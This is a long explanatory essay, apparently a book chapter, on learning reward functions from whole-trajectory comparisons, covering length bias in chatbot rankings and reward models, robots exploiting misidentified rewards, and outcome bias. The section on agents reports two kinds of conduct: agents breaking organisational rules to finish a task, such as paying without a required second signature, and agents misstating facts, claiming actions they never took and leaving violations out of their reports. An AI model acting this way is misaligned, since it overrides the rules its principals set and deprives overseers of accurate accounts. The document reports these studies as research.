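Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, start from the observation that any reward has endless possible splits, most of them uninteresting. One could give every part an equal share, for example, or give everything to the first part. They look for parts that an agent can collect one at a time. Let πⱼ be the best policy for collecting part j, and let Uᵢ(πⱼ) be how much of part i it collects. They choose the split that maximises

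J = (sum of Uᵢ(πᵢ) over all parts) − (sum of Uᵢ(πⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j)

So each policy should collect a lot of its own part and little of the others.

The algorithm uses one neural network to divide the reward in each state into shares and trains a separate network to collect each share. It runs all the resulting policies from the same starting states, measures what each one collects, and adjusts the shares to increase J. This requires a known total reward and an environment it can reset to any chosen state.

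Grimm and Singh first tried their method on a grid of 25 cells with a reward in each corner. When asked for two parts, the program divided the grid into halves, and when asked for four, it made each corner a separate part. Some runs went wrong early and put all four corners into one part, so they gave extra weight to whichever part was collecting the least reward. In three Atari video games, the parts mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. This fits a theorem in the paper that policies for well-separated parts must spend their time in different places.

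An end and the means to it usually cannot be separated in this way. For example, the third driver at the junction gets 0.5 for taking the coast road and 1.5 for reaching the warehouse. The table gives J for two splits, assuming that a policy with no reward to collect picks a road at random.

| Where the roads lead | Coast in one part, warehouse in the other | Both in one part, the other empty |
|---|---|---|
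| Coast road to the warehouse | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Inland road to the warehouse | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |

On the original map, the method puts the end and the means in the same part, because nobody can collect one without the other. After the rebuilding, it separates them, although the driver's preferences haven't changed. The extra weights would prevent an empty part on the original map, but any split with 1 in each part would then score best, regardless of where each 1 came from.

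The method also divides the reward state by state, so it could find different parts in the arrival reward and the bridge reward, even though both fit the same comparisons of complete plans.

### Sharks, divers and oxygen

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removes the need to reset the environment. The program predicts a probability distribution for each part's total future reward and combines these into a distribution for the overall total, treating the parts as independent even though they usually aren't. It learns by making the combined prediction match the rewards it receives. A small bonus for splits in which the parts' best actions have different consequences discourages uninteresting splits, such as giving each part half the reward.

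This method played better than Rainbow, a strong earlier program, on all six Atari games tested. The split is easiest to interpret in *Seaquest*, where a submarine scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers and has to surface for oxygen. When the reward was split into two parts, one dominated while the submarine was near the surface, rescuing divers and refilling its oxygen, and the other dominated while it was shooting sharks. A submarine that followed only the second part soon ran out of oxygen.

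These parts are meaningful, but they don't separate ends from means. The first part combines rescuing divers, which is an end in this game, with getting oxygen, which is a means of staying alive, because both happen at the surface. The second part contains a separate end. Both decomposition methods are designed to find separate sources of reward, which can help a program learn to play. An owner who wants to know *why* the submarine should surface would still have to look inside the first part.

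### Did the longer answer win because it was longer?

People who compare chatbots usually judge whole answers. An answer is a complete trajectory whose steps are tokens (words or pieces of words). Its content is the closest thing to a result, while its length, formatting and tone are closer to means. Researchers want to separate the two because people often prefer longer answers, and it is easier to train a chatbot to write long answers than correct ones.

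Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two unnamed chatbots and asks which is better. It ranks the chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model that gives each one a strength β. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site added style to this model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here z₁ is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, then rescaled. The other z's are calculated the same way for headings, bold text and lists. The program fits the strengths and the style weights γ together, then ranks the chatbots by strength alone.

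Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Some ranks changed a lot:

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

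The weight for lists was 0.111 when the model left out length, more than three times as high as when it included length. The higher weight probably reflected the length of the answers that contained lists. In the same way, the weight for length may reflect something the model still leaves out.

The regression can separate strength from length only because real chatbots' answers vary in length. Suppose instead that chatbot A always wrote 400 tokens, chatbot B always wrote 200, and A won 69% of the time. A's advantage of 0.8 in log-odds could then be all strength, all length, or a strength advantage of 1.2 minus a length penalty of 0.4. This is the same ambiguity as the f at the start of the section.

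That variation isn't random, however, because a chatbot may write more when it has more to include. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If the regression attributes the benefit of good reasoning to length, it underrates the chatbot that reasoned well.

In the ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. In the same analysis, people also preferred answers that took longer to load, though hardly anyone can want to wait. Scale AI suggests that users may associate waiting with careful thought, or that some unmeasured feature is responsible. If slower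 answers are sometimes better, controlling for loading time removes part of that difference in quality from the ranking.

Adjustments are safer for features that have nothing to do with the answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began correcting for a tendency to favor the answer on the left in one type of comparison. Being on the left doesn't make an answer more useful, and if the site assigns sides at random, better answers won't appear there more often.

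### Taking length out of a reward model

Similar corrections are common in chatbot training, where a *reward model* learned from comparisons scores the chatbot's answers. *CoLD* (2025) lists several. One subtracts a penalty proportional to the answer's length. Another subtracts the estimated average score of answers of about the same length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts features such as paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, as well as length.

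Researchers often judge these corrections by how much they reduce the correlation between score and length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 for its method, the lowest among the methods it compares. If better answers tend to be longer, the right correlation isn't zero, so it's hard to say how good this result is.

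*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a better test, measuring whether length changes the score when correctness stays the same. Mathematical answers suit this test because researchers can shorten or lengthen them while keeping them correct. Like the tunnel, a longer version of the same answer changes one feature and leaves the other alone. On this test, an older reward model favored long-winded answers, while some of the best current ones overcorrected and penalized them.

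A correction can also move the problem somewhere else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model on this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times for each value. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the share of open-ended factual questions that the model got right fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty affected neither confidence nor accuracy on the open-ended questions, so the penalty caused these shifts. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident.

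They also prove that tests on a fixed collection of answers can't detect this problem. In their construction, the same correction improves one trained model, makes another worse and shifts the bias of a third to a different feature. The three began training from different models, but every score computed on the fixed collection is identical, even if the researcher knows the true quality of each answer in it. To tell the three cases apart, researchers have to measure the true quality of the answers that the models write after training and check features other than the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported all the evidence needed.

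When re-tested on one set of questions, the method that subtracts the average score for each length cut the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, measured across the answers to all the questions pooled together. Among answers to the same question, however, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

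### What a theorem can promise

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can sometimes recover the wanted factors behind people's preferences and discard the unwanted ones. The first theorem uses a measurable stand-in for the unwanted influence, such as length, and counts a hidden factor as wanted only if it is statistically independent of that stand-in. If the other factors vary enough with the stand-in, the program can recover all the information in the wanted ones.

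The proof doesn't show that readers want exactly the factors that are independent of length. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so this method would discard thoroughness along with padding. If we used danger as the stand-in on the dispatcher's original roads, the method would discard arrival time too.

Their second theorem doesn't require a stand-in, but it does require several people whose rewards are weighted sums of different sets of factors. If the sets vary enough, the program can recover the factors that everyone shares. Ng and colleagues treat these shared factors as the wanted ones by assuming that everyone responds to every wanted factor and that no unwanted factor influences everyone. They acknowledge that a program couldn't distinguish a bias everyone shares from a real preference.

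This separates shared preferences from individual ones, which is useful for some purposes but doesn't separate ends from means. If every dispatcher dislikes danger and only some are in a hurry, the program keeps danger, a means feature, and discards arrival time, the only end on the list.

### When style is what the reader asked for

Sometimes style is what the user asked for, and the corrections discussed so far would subtract it. In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to Chatbot Arena's list of controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Cheerful answers generally did well, and very positive ones beat negative ones 78% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insulting answer. A correction that subtracts the effect of the insults would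 also remove credit for following the request.

Length can work the same way. Suppose chatbot A always writes long answers, while chatbot B writes short answers to simple questions and long answers to difficult ones. They are equally accurate, but readers value a short answer to a simple question by 1 more than a long one. B then wins 73% of the comparisons on simple questions and half of those on difficult ones. The regression fits these results perfectly with equal strengths for the two chatbots and a weight of −1 on extra length. B's strength score therefore gives it no credit for matching length to difficulty, which is the only thing it does better.

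A single weight for length also assumes that length matters equally for every question. As with the parcels and the child, the value of a way of doing something can depend on what it is for. Arena found that style had different effects in comparisons of chatbots that search the web, so in August 2025 it returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model as the default for those comparisons. One method in *CoLD* separates length from quality, then recombines them in proportions suited to each question. This allows for readers who want detail, but it drops the assumption that length is always a bias.

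Economists often don't subtract style. Caoui, who models people's choices between chatbots as consumer demand, attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to more intelligent models, and 71% for coding. The rest also counts as a benefit. Someone building a leaderboard of reasoning ability may reasonably want to remove it, while someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may not. The votes can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about what counts as an end.

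## What has gone wrong when rewards were learned from whole trajectories?

Once a program has learned a reward function from comparisons, it usually searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The search can lead to situations that the comparisons didn't cover, where reward functions that fit the answers equally well rank behaviours differently. Most of the documented failures involve simulated agents. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, which is old for this field, but the problem is still current.

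### A spoon behind the head

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated robots doing three tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they defined the true reward with a formula and used it, rather than human judgments, to decide every comparison. The trajectories came from a robot that was trained on the true reward but made to act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. Pairing each of 324 trajectories with every other gave 52,326 comparisons.

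A neural network learned a reward function from these answers. On 1,770 new pairs, it picked the better trajectory between 93% and 98% of the time. Tien and colleagues then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
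| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the robots doesn't explain this. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned function found behaviour that scored highly on it, earning 277 points against only 124 for the robot trained on the true reward. On the true reward, the two robots scored −27 and 129 respectively.

The feeding robot's mistake is easy to reconstruct. The true reward penalises the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network instead learned to penalise the *signed* distance, which becomes negative when the spoon passes the mouth. With some made-up positions:

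| Position of the spoon | Distance | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 20 | 20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm behind the mouth | 15 | −15 |

The two measures are the same in front of the face. Most of the recorded trajectories approached from the front, so penalising either measure fitted the answers well. But a robot that minimises signed distance does best by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The new pairs came from the same kind of trajectories, so they didn't reveal the mistake. Recordings with the spoon behind the head would have revealed it, just as the tunnel revealed the difference between drivers P and Q.

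The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Its true reward depends on effort and the distance to the target, not on how fast the joints turn. In the recordings, joint speed happened to correlate weakly with reward, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. The new robot spun much faster than any recorded robot, so even this slight reward for speed produced a huge score. The network also rewarded force at one of the two joints, although the true reward penalises it. In this case the network did get the means wrong, on both speed and effort.

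### More data, and a missing end

More comparisons helped the feeding robot most. Its success rate was 6% with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Over the same range, the reaching robot improved only from 4% to 10% and the scratching robot from 0% to 1.3%.

In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest robot, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and retrained. The network still did well on test pairs and the robot still did badly, even though the data now included the robot's strange behaviour.

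Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, improved the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help the feeding robot, because removing irrelevant features can't fix a program that misuses a relevant one, in this case the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

The scratching task was hard for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved since the last touch and doesn't press too hard. The network had all this information but couldn't learn to combine it, even with more data and perfect answers. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues supplied the desired end themselves, by adding a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

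In the most instructive test for our question, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward network's inputs. The feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so only the reward network needed it. With no input showing whether the person had eaten, the network rewarded moving the spoon toward the mouth, which is only a means to feeding someone.

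These experiments show how easily a program can confuse features that vary together. They don't show whether comparisons can recover how people want a task done, because all the comparisons came from a formula. The formula for the feeding task does cover some aspects of conduct, such as whether food hits the person and how much force the robot applies to them. But Tien and colleagues measured overall performance, not whether the network had given these terms the right weights.

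### Rewards that only work once

Many programs learn the reward function and the behaviour together, alternating between practice and new comparisons. If the agent ends up behaving well, that doesn't by itself show that the reward function is right. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested learned reward functions by freezing them and using them to train new agents from scratch.

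McKinney and colleagues ran one of their tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They used a formula to answer 2,000 comparisons, which were of 50-step segments rather than complete trajectories. They varied how long the original agent practised, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. At each level they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. The original agent ran better with more practice, but the new agents ran worse.

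Their explanation is that a well-practised agent produces almost only good running to compare. The network then learns to tell good running from very good running, but learns little about how a beginner should improve. The learned reward therefore gives a new agent poor guidance while it is still a beginner. This is a hypothesis, and extra practice did no such harm in a small grid world.

A simpler failure occurred in a different grid world with two rooms, where the agent was rewarded for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, so the comparisons hardly restricted the rewards the network could assign there, and it sometimes assigned high ones by mistake. Some new agents pursued these and earned almost none of the real reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards from five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Separate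 networks tend to err in different places, so averaging shrinks the errors.

Potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so it can't explain why an agent pursues invented rewards. But it can make good behaviour easier or harder to learn, so a new agent's failure doesn't always prove that the reward function favours the wrong behaviour.

### A glass of water at the goal

Programs often have to learn from a fixed set of recordings, which is called *offline* learning. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading features for this setting. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water settles only after it arrives. A program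 might therefore learn to reward still water, and an agent can keep the water still by never moving.

In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour was usually the same during training but varied in the test. Chen and colleagues also limited poor trajectories to a tenth of the recordings in all six tasks, because real failures are costly and data sets tend to contain few of them. Having few poor trajectories makes the data less informative, because those are the ones in which the agent is likely to stop somewhere other than the goal.

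On a task with a strip of lava in the way, an ordinary program with 300 comparisons earned an average of 8.7 over five runs. The standard deviation was large, at 12.8, because some runs learned the misleading feature instead of the goal. Chen and colleagues' method chooses informative recordings and sorts them into a ranked list, which can yield many more comparisons. It earned an average of 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a separate test with 25 runs of each, it failed twice and the ordinary program failed six times, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

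Information gain and volume removal, the rules for choosing questions, mostly did no better than the ordinary program. The ordinary program needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the new method. More data can solve this problem as long as some recordings show still water without arrival, or arrival without still water.

Recent work still starts from the same problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes reward models that rely on features that merely accompany the preferred trajectories, and agents that fail when those features change. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats the length and style of chatbot answers as such features and aims to make the reward insensitive to them.

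### How many trips are enough?

The failures raise the question of whether judgements of whole trajectories are simply too little to learn from. In June 2026, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, gave a mathematical answer for fixed recordings. Suppose each trip has H steps, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the program sees only a noisy total for each trip. To find a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best, it is enough to have about

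C × H⁴ / ε²

recorded trips, ignoring logarithmic factors. C measures coverage. If C is 2, no step is more than twice as common under the best policy as it is in the recordings.

Three conditions have to hold:

- The true reward function is among the candidates that the program considers. It must also be a sum of rewards for single steps, which rules out the dispatcher who likes variety.
- The program can represent the value of each policy, and can update its estimates of value accurately under every candidate reward function.
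- The recordings cover the steps that the best policy takes, so that C is finite and preferably small.

The number of trips can't be reduced much. Ren and Xie prove that some problems require about H⁴/ε² trips, even when nothing happens by chance, there are only two actions and C is at most 2. When the program receives a reward for every step, the known lower limit is H³/ε². The extra factor of H comes from receiving one total instead of H separate rewards.

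For a fixed ε, doubling the length of a trip therefore requires 16 times as many trips. If we allow the error to grow in proportion to the length, it requires four times as many. That is much more data, but collecting it can still be feasible. Comparisons do about as well as noisy totals, because the required number depends on H and C in the same way, apart from constants that reflect how people's answers depend on the returns.

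In the feeding robot study, good behaviour was probably well covered, because Tien and colleagues' recordings included the trained robot at its best. But their program relied on one fitted reward function everywhere, including behind the person's head. Ren and Xie's pessimistic algorithm instead considers all the reward and value functions that fit the data reasonably well, and evaluates each policy with the ones that make it look worst compared with the recorded behaviour. It would give a, plan to move the spoon behind the head a poor rating, because the recordings don't rule out a reward function that penalises that movement.

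Pessimism may be harder to achieve with a real neural network. When Tien and colleagues penalised a robot for straying from the recorded behaviour, it learned to get around the penalty and performed even worse.

The guarantee also covers only the quality of the behaviour, so a program that learned the bridge reward instead of the arrival reward could still satisfy it.

The problem is much worse when a trip counts only if every step is correct. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, each with one correct and one wrong turn. A van that turns at random succeeds about once in a million trips, and the dispatcher rejects all the others alike, whether the driver made one mistake or twenty. Ren and Xie prove that the number of recordings needed for such tasks can double with each added step, even when the recordings cover each separate step well. For 20 junctions, their bound means that no method can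 guarantee an average success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best with fewer than about 260,000 trips. A few trips would be enough if the dispatcher marked each turn separately.

This matters because many rules about how a task is done have the same form. A driver has kept off the playground only if no part of the trip crossed it, and has been honest with a customer only if every statement was true. But the proof assumes that acceptable trips are extremely rare. When most recorded trips obey the rule, a single rejected trip should narrow the problem to its few unusual steps.

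### Judging the decision by the result

People let a good outcome raise their rating of a bad decision, which a formula does only if it is written to. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions and gambles and how they turned out. In five studies, the students rated the thinking behind a decision, the decision maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still gave higher ratings when a decision turned out well than when the same decision turned out badly.

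The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it in a preregistered online study of 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and found an effect in the same direction. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. Studies with other material have also found the effect. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, 46 people judged decisions by parents, and their judgments of decisions with good and bad results differed by an average of 1.7 standard deviations. The effect appeared in all four dilemmas, though its size varied.

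Most of this evidence comes from ratings, and comparisons may be less affected. According to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, the effect shrinks when the same person judges a decision with both results. Similarly, someone who sees two recordings side by side may notice that the drivers made the same choices.

Even a small bias toward judging by results could matter. The dispatcher who judges decisions, loses 700 from a crash and doesn't dislike the road itself should be equally likely to pick either of two trips that involved the same decisions, even if one ended safely and the other in a crash. But if the result accounts for just 0.5% of the verdict, it adds 0.005 × 700 = 3.5 to the safe trip's advantage, and the dispatcher picks that trip 97% of the time. A researcher would conclude that the dispatcher judges outcomes, even though decisions account for 99.5%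 of the verdict.

A larger bias also makes dangerous roads look better than they are. On a road with a danger of 5, 995 trips in 1,000 end safely, so almost every recording shows a good result. The unbiased dispatcher prefers the tunnel to an equally quick trip on this road 94% of the time. If the result accounts for half of the verdict, that falls to 80%, and the program learns a penalty of 0.35 per point of danger instead of 0.7, even though the dispatcher's opinion of danger hasn't changed.

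The question we ask can also lead people to judge a trip by its result. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two imagined trips through a maze, produced by a program whose model of the maze contains errors. One reaches the goal in seven steps, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. Someone asked which trip does the task better may well choose the faster one, and the program then learns to favor going through walls. The same person would probably reject that trip if asked which one is more realistic.

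This example is an illustration, not an experiment on people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use judgements of realism to correct the program's model of the world instead of its reward function. In a test on ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 simulated judgements raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 88% to 97%. Two questions about the same pair of plans can produce opposite answers. A person asked "Which is better?" has to decide whether succeeding in an impossible or forbidden way counts.

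### When the result passes and the conduct doesn't

The same ambiguity now affects AI agents, programs that use tools for tasks such as changing a booking or paying an invoice. Many tests of agents check mainly whether the task ended in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed the successes on one such test, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They counted a success as corrupt if the agent had broken a company rule, misstated a rule or a fact, claimed to have done something it hadn't, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

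| Agent | Shop: passed | Shop: passed properly | Airline: passed | Airline: passed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the setting. Counting violations also reversed a ranking in the shop setting, where Mistral had beaten Kimi on results alone. GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own, which is a weakness. But Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each agent. These are no longer the strongest agents, so the percentages are out of date, but any agent can still pass a results check while committing violations.

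Some of these violations are hard to classify as conduct. A customer who leaves believing the wrong refund amount has suffered a bad result, even if the company's database is correct. A false statement counts as a bad result if the customer's beliefs are among the results the test lists, and otherwise as a fault in how the task was done. The results listed in the test were mostly database entries.

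Violations also differ in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an agent that correctly cancelled two duplicate flights and received a full score. Their program found that the agent had also broken several rules. It had written to the customer while making a change, remarked that her itinerary now made more sense, and failed to check that the cancellations had gone through. Skipping the check could cause real trouble, but hardly anyone would reject the whole trajectory because of the remark. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they count all violations as equally disqualifying.

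A more serious conflict arises when an agent can finish only by breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 such situations, set in seven simulated organisations. In one, a company requires two signatures before a payment, but one is missing and nobody is available to sign. The agent can do part of the job and report back, or it can find a way to pay without the second signature.

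When the rule appeared only in an internal document, agents broke it in 32% of runs. They broke it in 44% of runs when their instructions told them not to stop until the task was done and a program sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. When the user had stated the same rule directly, they broke it in 5% of runs without this pressure and 8.5% with it. Under the same pressure, one agent broke the documented rules in 1% of runs and another in 90%.

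The agents had rarely overlooked the rules they broke. When the agents were under pressure to finish, 98% of the violations of documented rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for going ahead.

The study tested finished models and didn't trace how they had learned the behaviour, so it doesn't prove that learning from whole trajectories caused it. But it does show how such learning could reinforce the behaviour. Lee and colleagues designed the tasks so that even the best run within the rules falls slightly short of the goal, which means someone who compares only results will always prefer the run that broke the rule.

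In these tasks, finishing the job and breaking the rule always go together. Someone who sees the full record and still chooses the run that broke the rule might therefore care a great deal about the payment or very little about signatures. Lee and colleagues also built versions of each task in which the same action is allowed, to check whether agents were being too cautious. These versions supply the missing case, a finished job with no violation. Comparing such a run with one that finished by breaking the rule would isolate the objection to the conduct, much as the tunnel isolated danger.

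That comparison works only if the person knows about the rule and can see that the agent broke it. The rule may be in a document the person has never read, and the agents often left the violation out of their final reports.

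## Does it help to ask for reasons or to judge each step?

So far, the researcher has had to work out people's reasons from their choices. Asking for the reasons would be simpler. If the dispatcher picks the valley road over the cliff road and adds "because it's safer", we no longer have to wonder whether the dispatcher wanted the van to arrive late.

### Naming the feature that mattered

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes a program that learns how someone wants a car to drive from their choices and their reasons. The person watches two drives in a simulator, picks one, and names the feature most responsible for the preference, such as speed or distance from other cars.

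The program uses the Bradley-Terry formula for the choice and a similar one for the reason. Call the size of a feature's weight, multiplied by the size of the difference between the two plans, the feature's *contribution*. Then

P(naming feature f) = exp(β × contribution of f) / (sum of exp(β × contribution) over all features)

Here β measures how reliably people name the feature that contributed most. As in volume removal, the program keeps a plausibility for every possible set of weights θ. Bayes' rule now takes in both the choice c and the reason f:

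new plausibility of θ ∝ old plausibility of θ × P(c | θ) × P(f | θ)

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the choice and the reason are independent once the weights are known. So a person can pick the wrong drive by mistake and still name the right feature.

Suppose drivers P and Q compare the tunnel with a road that takes 40 minutes and has a danger of 5. The tunnel is better on both counts. Time contributes 1.0 to the tunnel's advantage for P and 0.6 for Q, while danger contributes 1.6 for P and 0.8 for Q. With β at 1 for both questions, P picks the tunnel 93% of the time and gives danger as the reason 65% of the time. For Q, the figures are 80% and 55%. If the driver is equally likely at first to be P or Q, the answer "the tunnel, because of the danger" raises the probability of P to 58%, compared with 54% for the choice alone.

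Once P has answered many times, this one pair of roads gives us both weights. P's choices show that the two contributions add up to 2.6, and P's reasons show that the contribution of danger is 0.6 larger. Without the reasons, we would need a second pair of roads.

Asking for reasons also fails with the original three roads. When the faster road is also the more dangerous one, the choice and the reason both depend on the contribution of danger minus the contribution of time. The dispatcher with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 picks the valley road over the cliff road in 69% of cases and names danger equally often. Someone who ignores time and subtracts 0.2 per point of danger gives the same answers at the same rates. Only the dispatcher with the locked gate stands out, by naming time in 69% of cases.

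The formula is part of the problem because it predicts that someone who doesn't care about time will still name it in 31% of answers. That seems unlikely, so real answers probably contain more information than the program extracts from them.

In simulations with seven features and up to 40 questions, asking for reasons brought the program's estimates closer to the true weights than comparisons alone did, whether or not the simulated people made mistakes. The simulations with mistakes gave asking for reasons some built-in advantage, because Basu and colleagues assumed that people compare more reliably when they also give reasons. Letting simulated people answer "I don't know" helped a little. Setting the program to allow for this answer made it learn much worse, apparently because it then chose less useful questions.

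Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each kind. In new situations, they preferred the car trained with reasons 74% of the time.

The assumption about reliability came from a pilot study with a few people. Their choices had a β of 5.65 when they also named features and 1.6 when they only compared. If one drive scores 0.5 higher than the other, people pick it 94% of the time at the first value and 69% at the second. Perhaps looking for a reason makes people compare more carefully, as the participants thought. But the program that asked for reasons also selected pairs that differed in very few features, and such pairs are easier to judge. To separate the two effects, Basu and colleagues would have had to show people the same pairs with and without asking for a reason.

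### "Move farther from the stove"

People who can give feedback in their own words don't need a list of features. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, showed people one trajectory at a time and let them type how it should change. Their program turns trajectories and sentences into lists of numbers. It learns how to do this from pairs of trajectories, each with a description of how the two differ, so that adding the numbers for "move farther from the stove" to a trajectory's numbers gives the numbers for a similar trajectory farther from the stove.

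The program infers from each remark that the person prefers the changed trajectory to the original and to the trajectories that other remarks would have produced. For example, someone who asks for more distance from the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the added distance was probably the more valuable improvement.

Ten people tried this with a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. In a survey, they scored the method 23.9% higher on average than ordinary comparisons. They also took 11.3% less time per question, even with the typing, because they watched only one trajectory. Nine of the ten found the method time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient, but more people found comparisons convenient than found the method convenient.

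A remark depends on the trajectory that prompts it. A dispatcher who has just watched a dangerous drive along the cliff may mention danger, but might talk only about delays after watching a drive on the valley road. The instructions in Yang and colleagues' study had also told people to avoid the pan for safety reasons, so the results don't show whether participants cared about the pan for some other reason.

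### "Why is that important?"

The reason "It was safer" shows that danger mattered, but a dispatcher who fears a crash and one who hates narrow roads would both give it.

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends following up everything people say they want with "why is that important?", then asking the same about each answer. If something matters only because it leads to something else, it is a *means objective*. If the person can give no further reason why it matters, it is a *fundamental objective* for the decision at hand.

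In one of Keeney's examples, people might want to shorten the distance that trucks carry hazardous waste. Asked why, they say that shorter trips mean fewer accidents, which expose fewer people to the waste, and that exposure harms health. Asked why health is important, they say that it simply is. Asking why also reveals when a means objective is misleading, since the shortest route may run through a city and expose more people.

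The dispatcher's answers might go from "safer" to "fewer crashes" to "nobody gets hurt", or they might stop immediately at "I can't stand that road". Either way, we learn something we couldn't learn by comparing the original roads.

Keeney's distinction between means and fundamental objectives depends on why people value something, so it doesn't match our lists of features. For example, early arrival is an end feature but usually a means objective, while avoiding a frightening road can be a fundamental objective.

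### Reasons that people make up

The questions work only if people know their own reasons, and psychologists have good evidence that they often don't. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in a 1977 article, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

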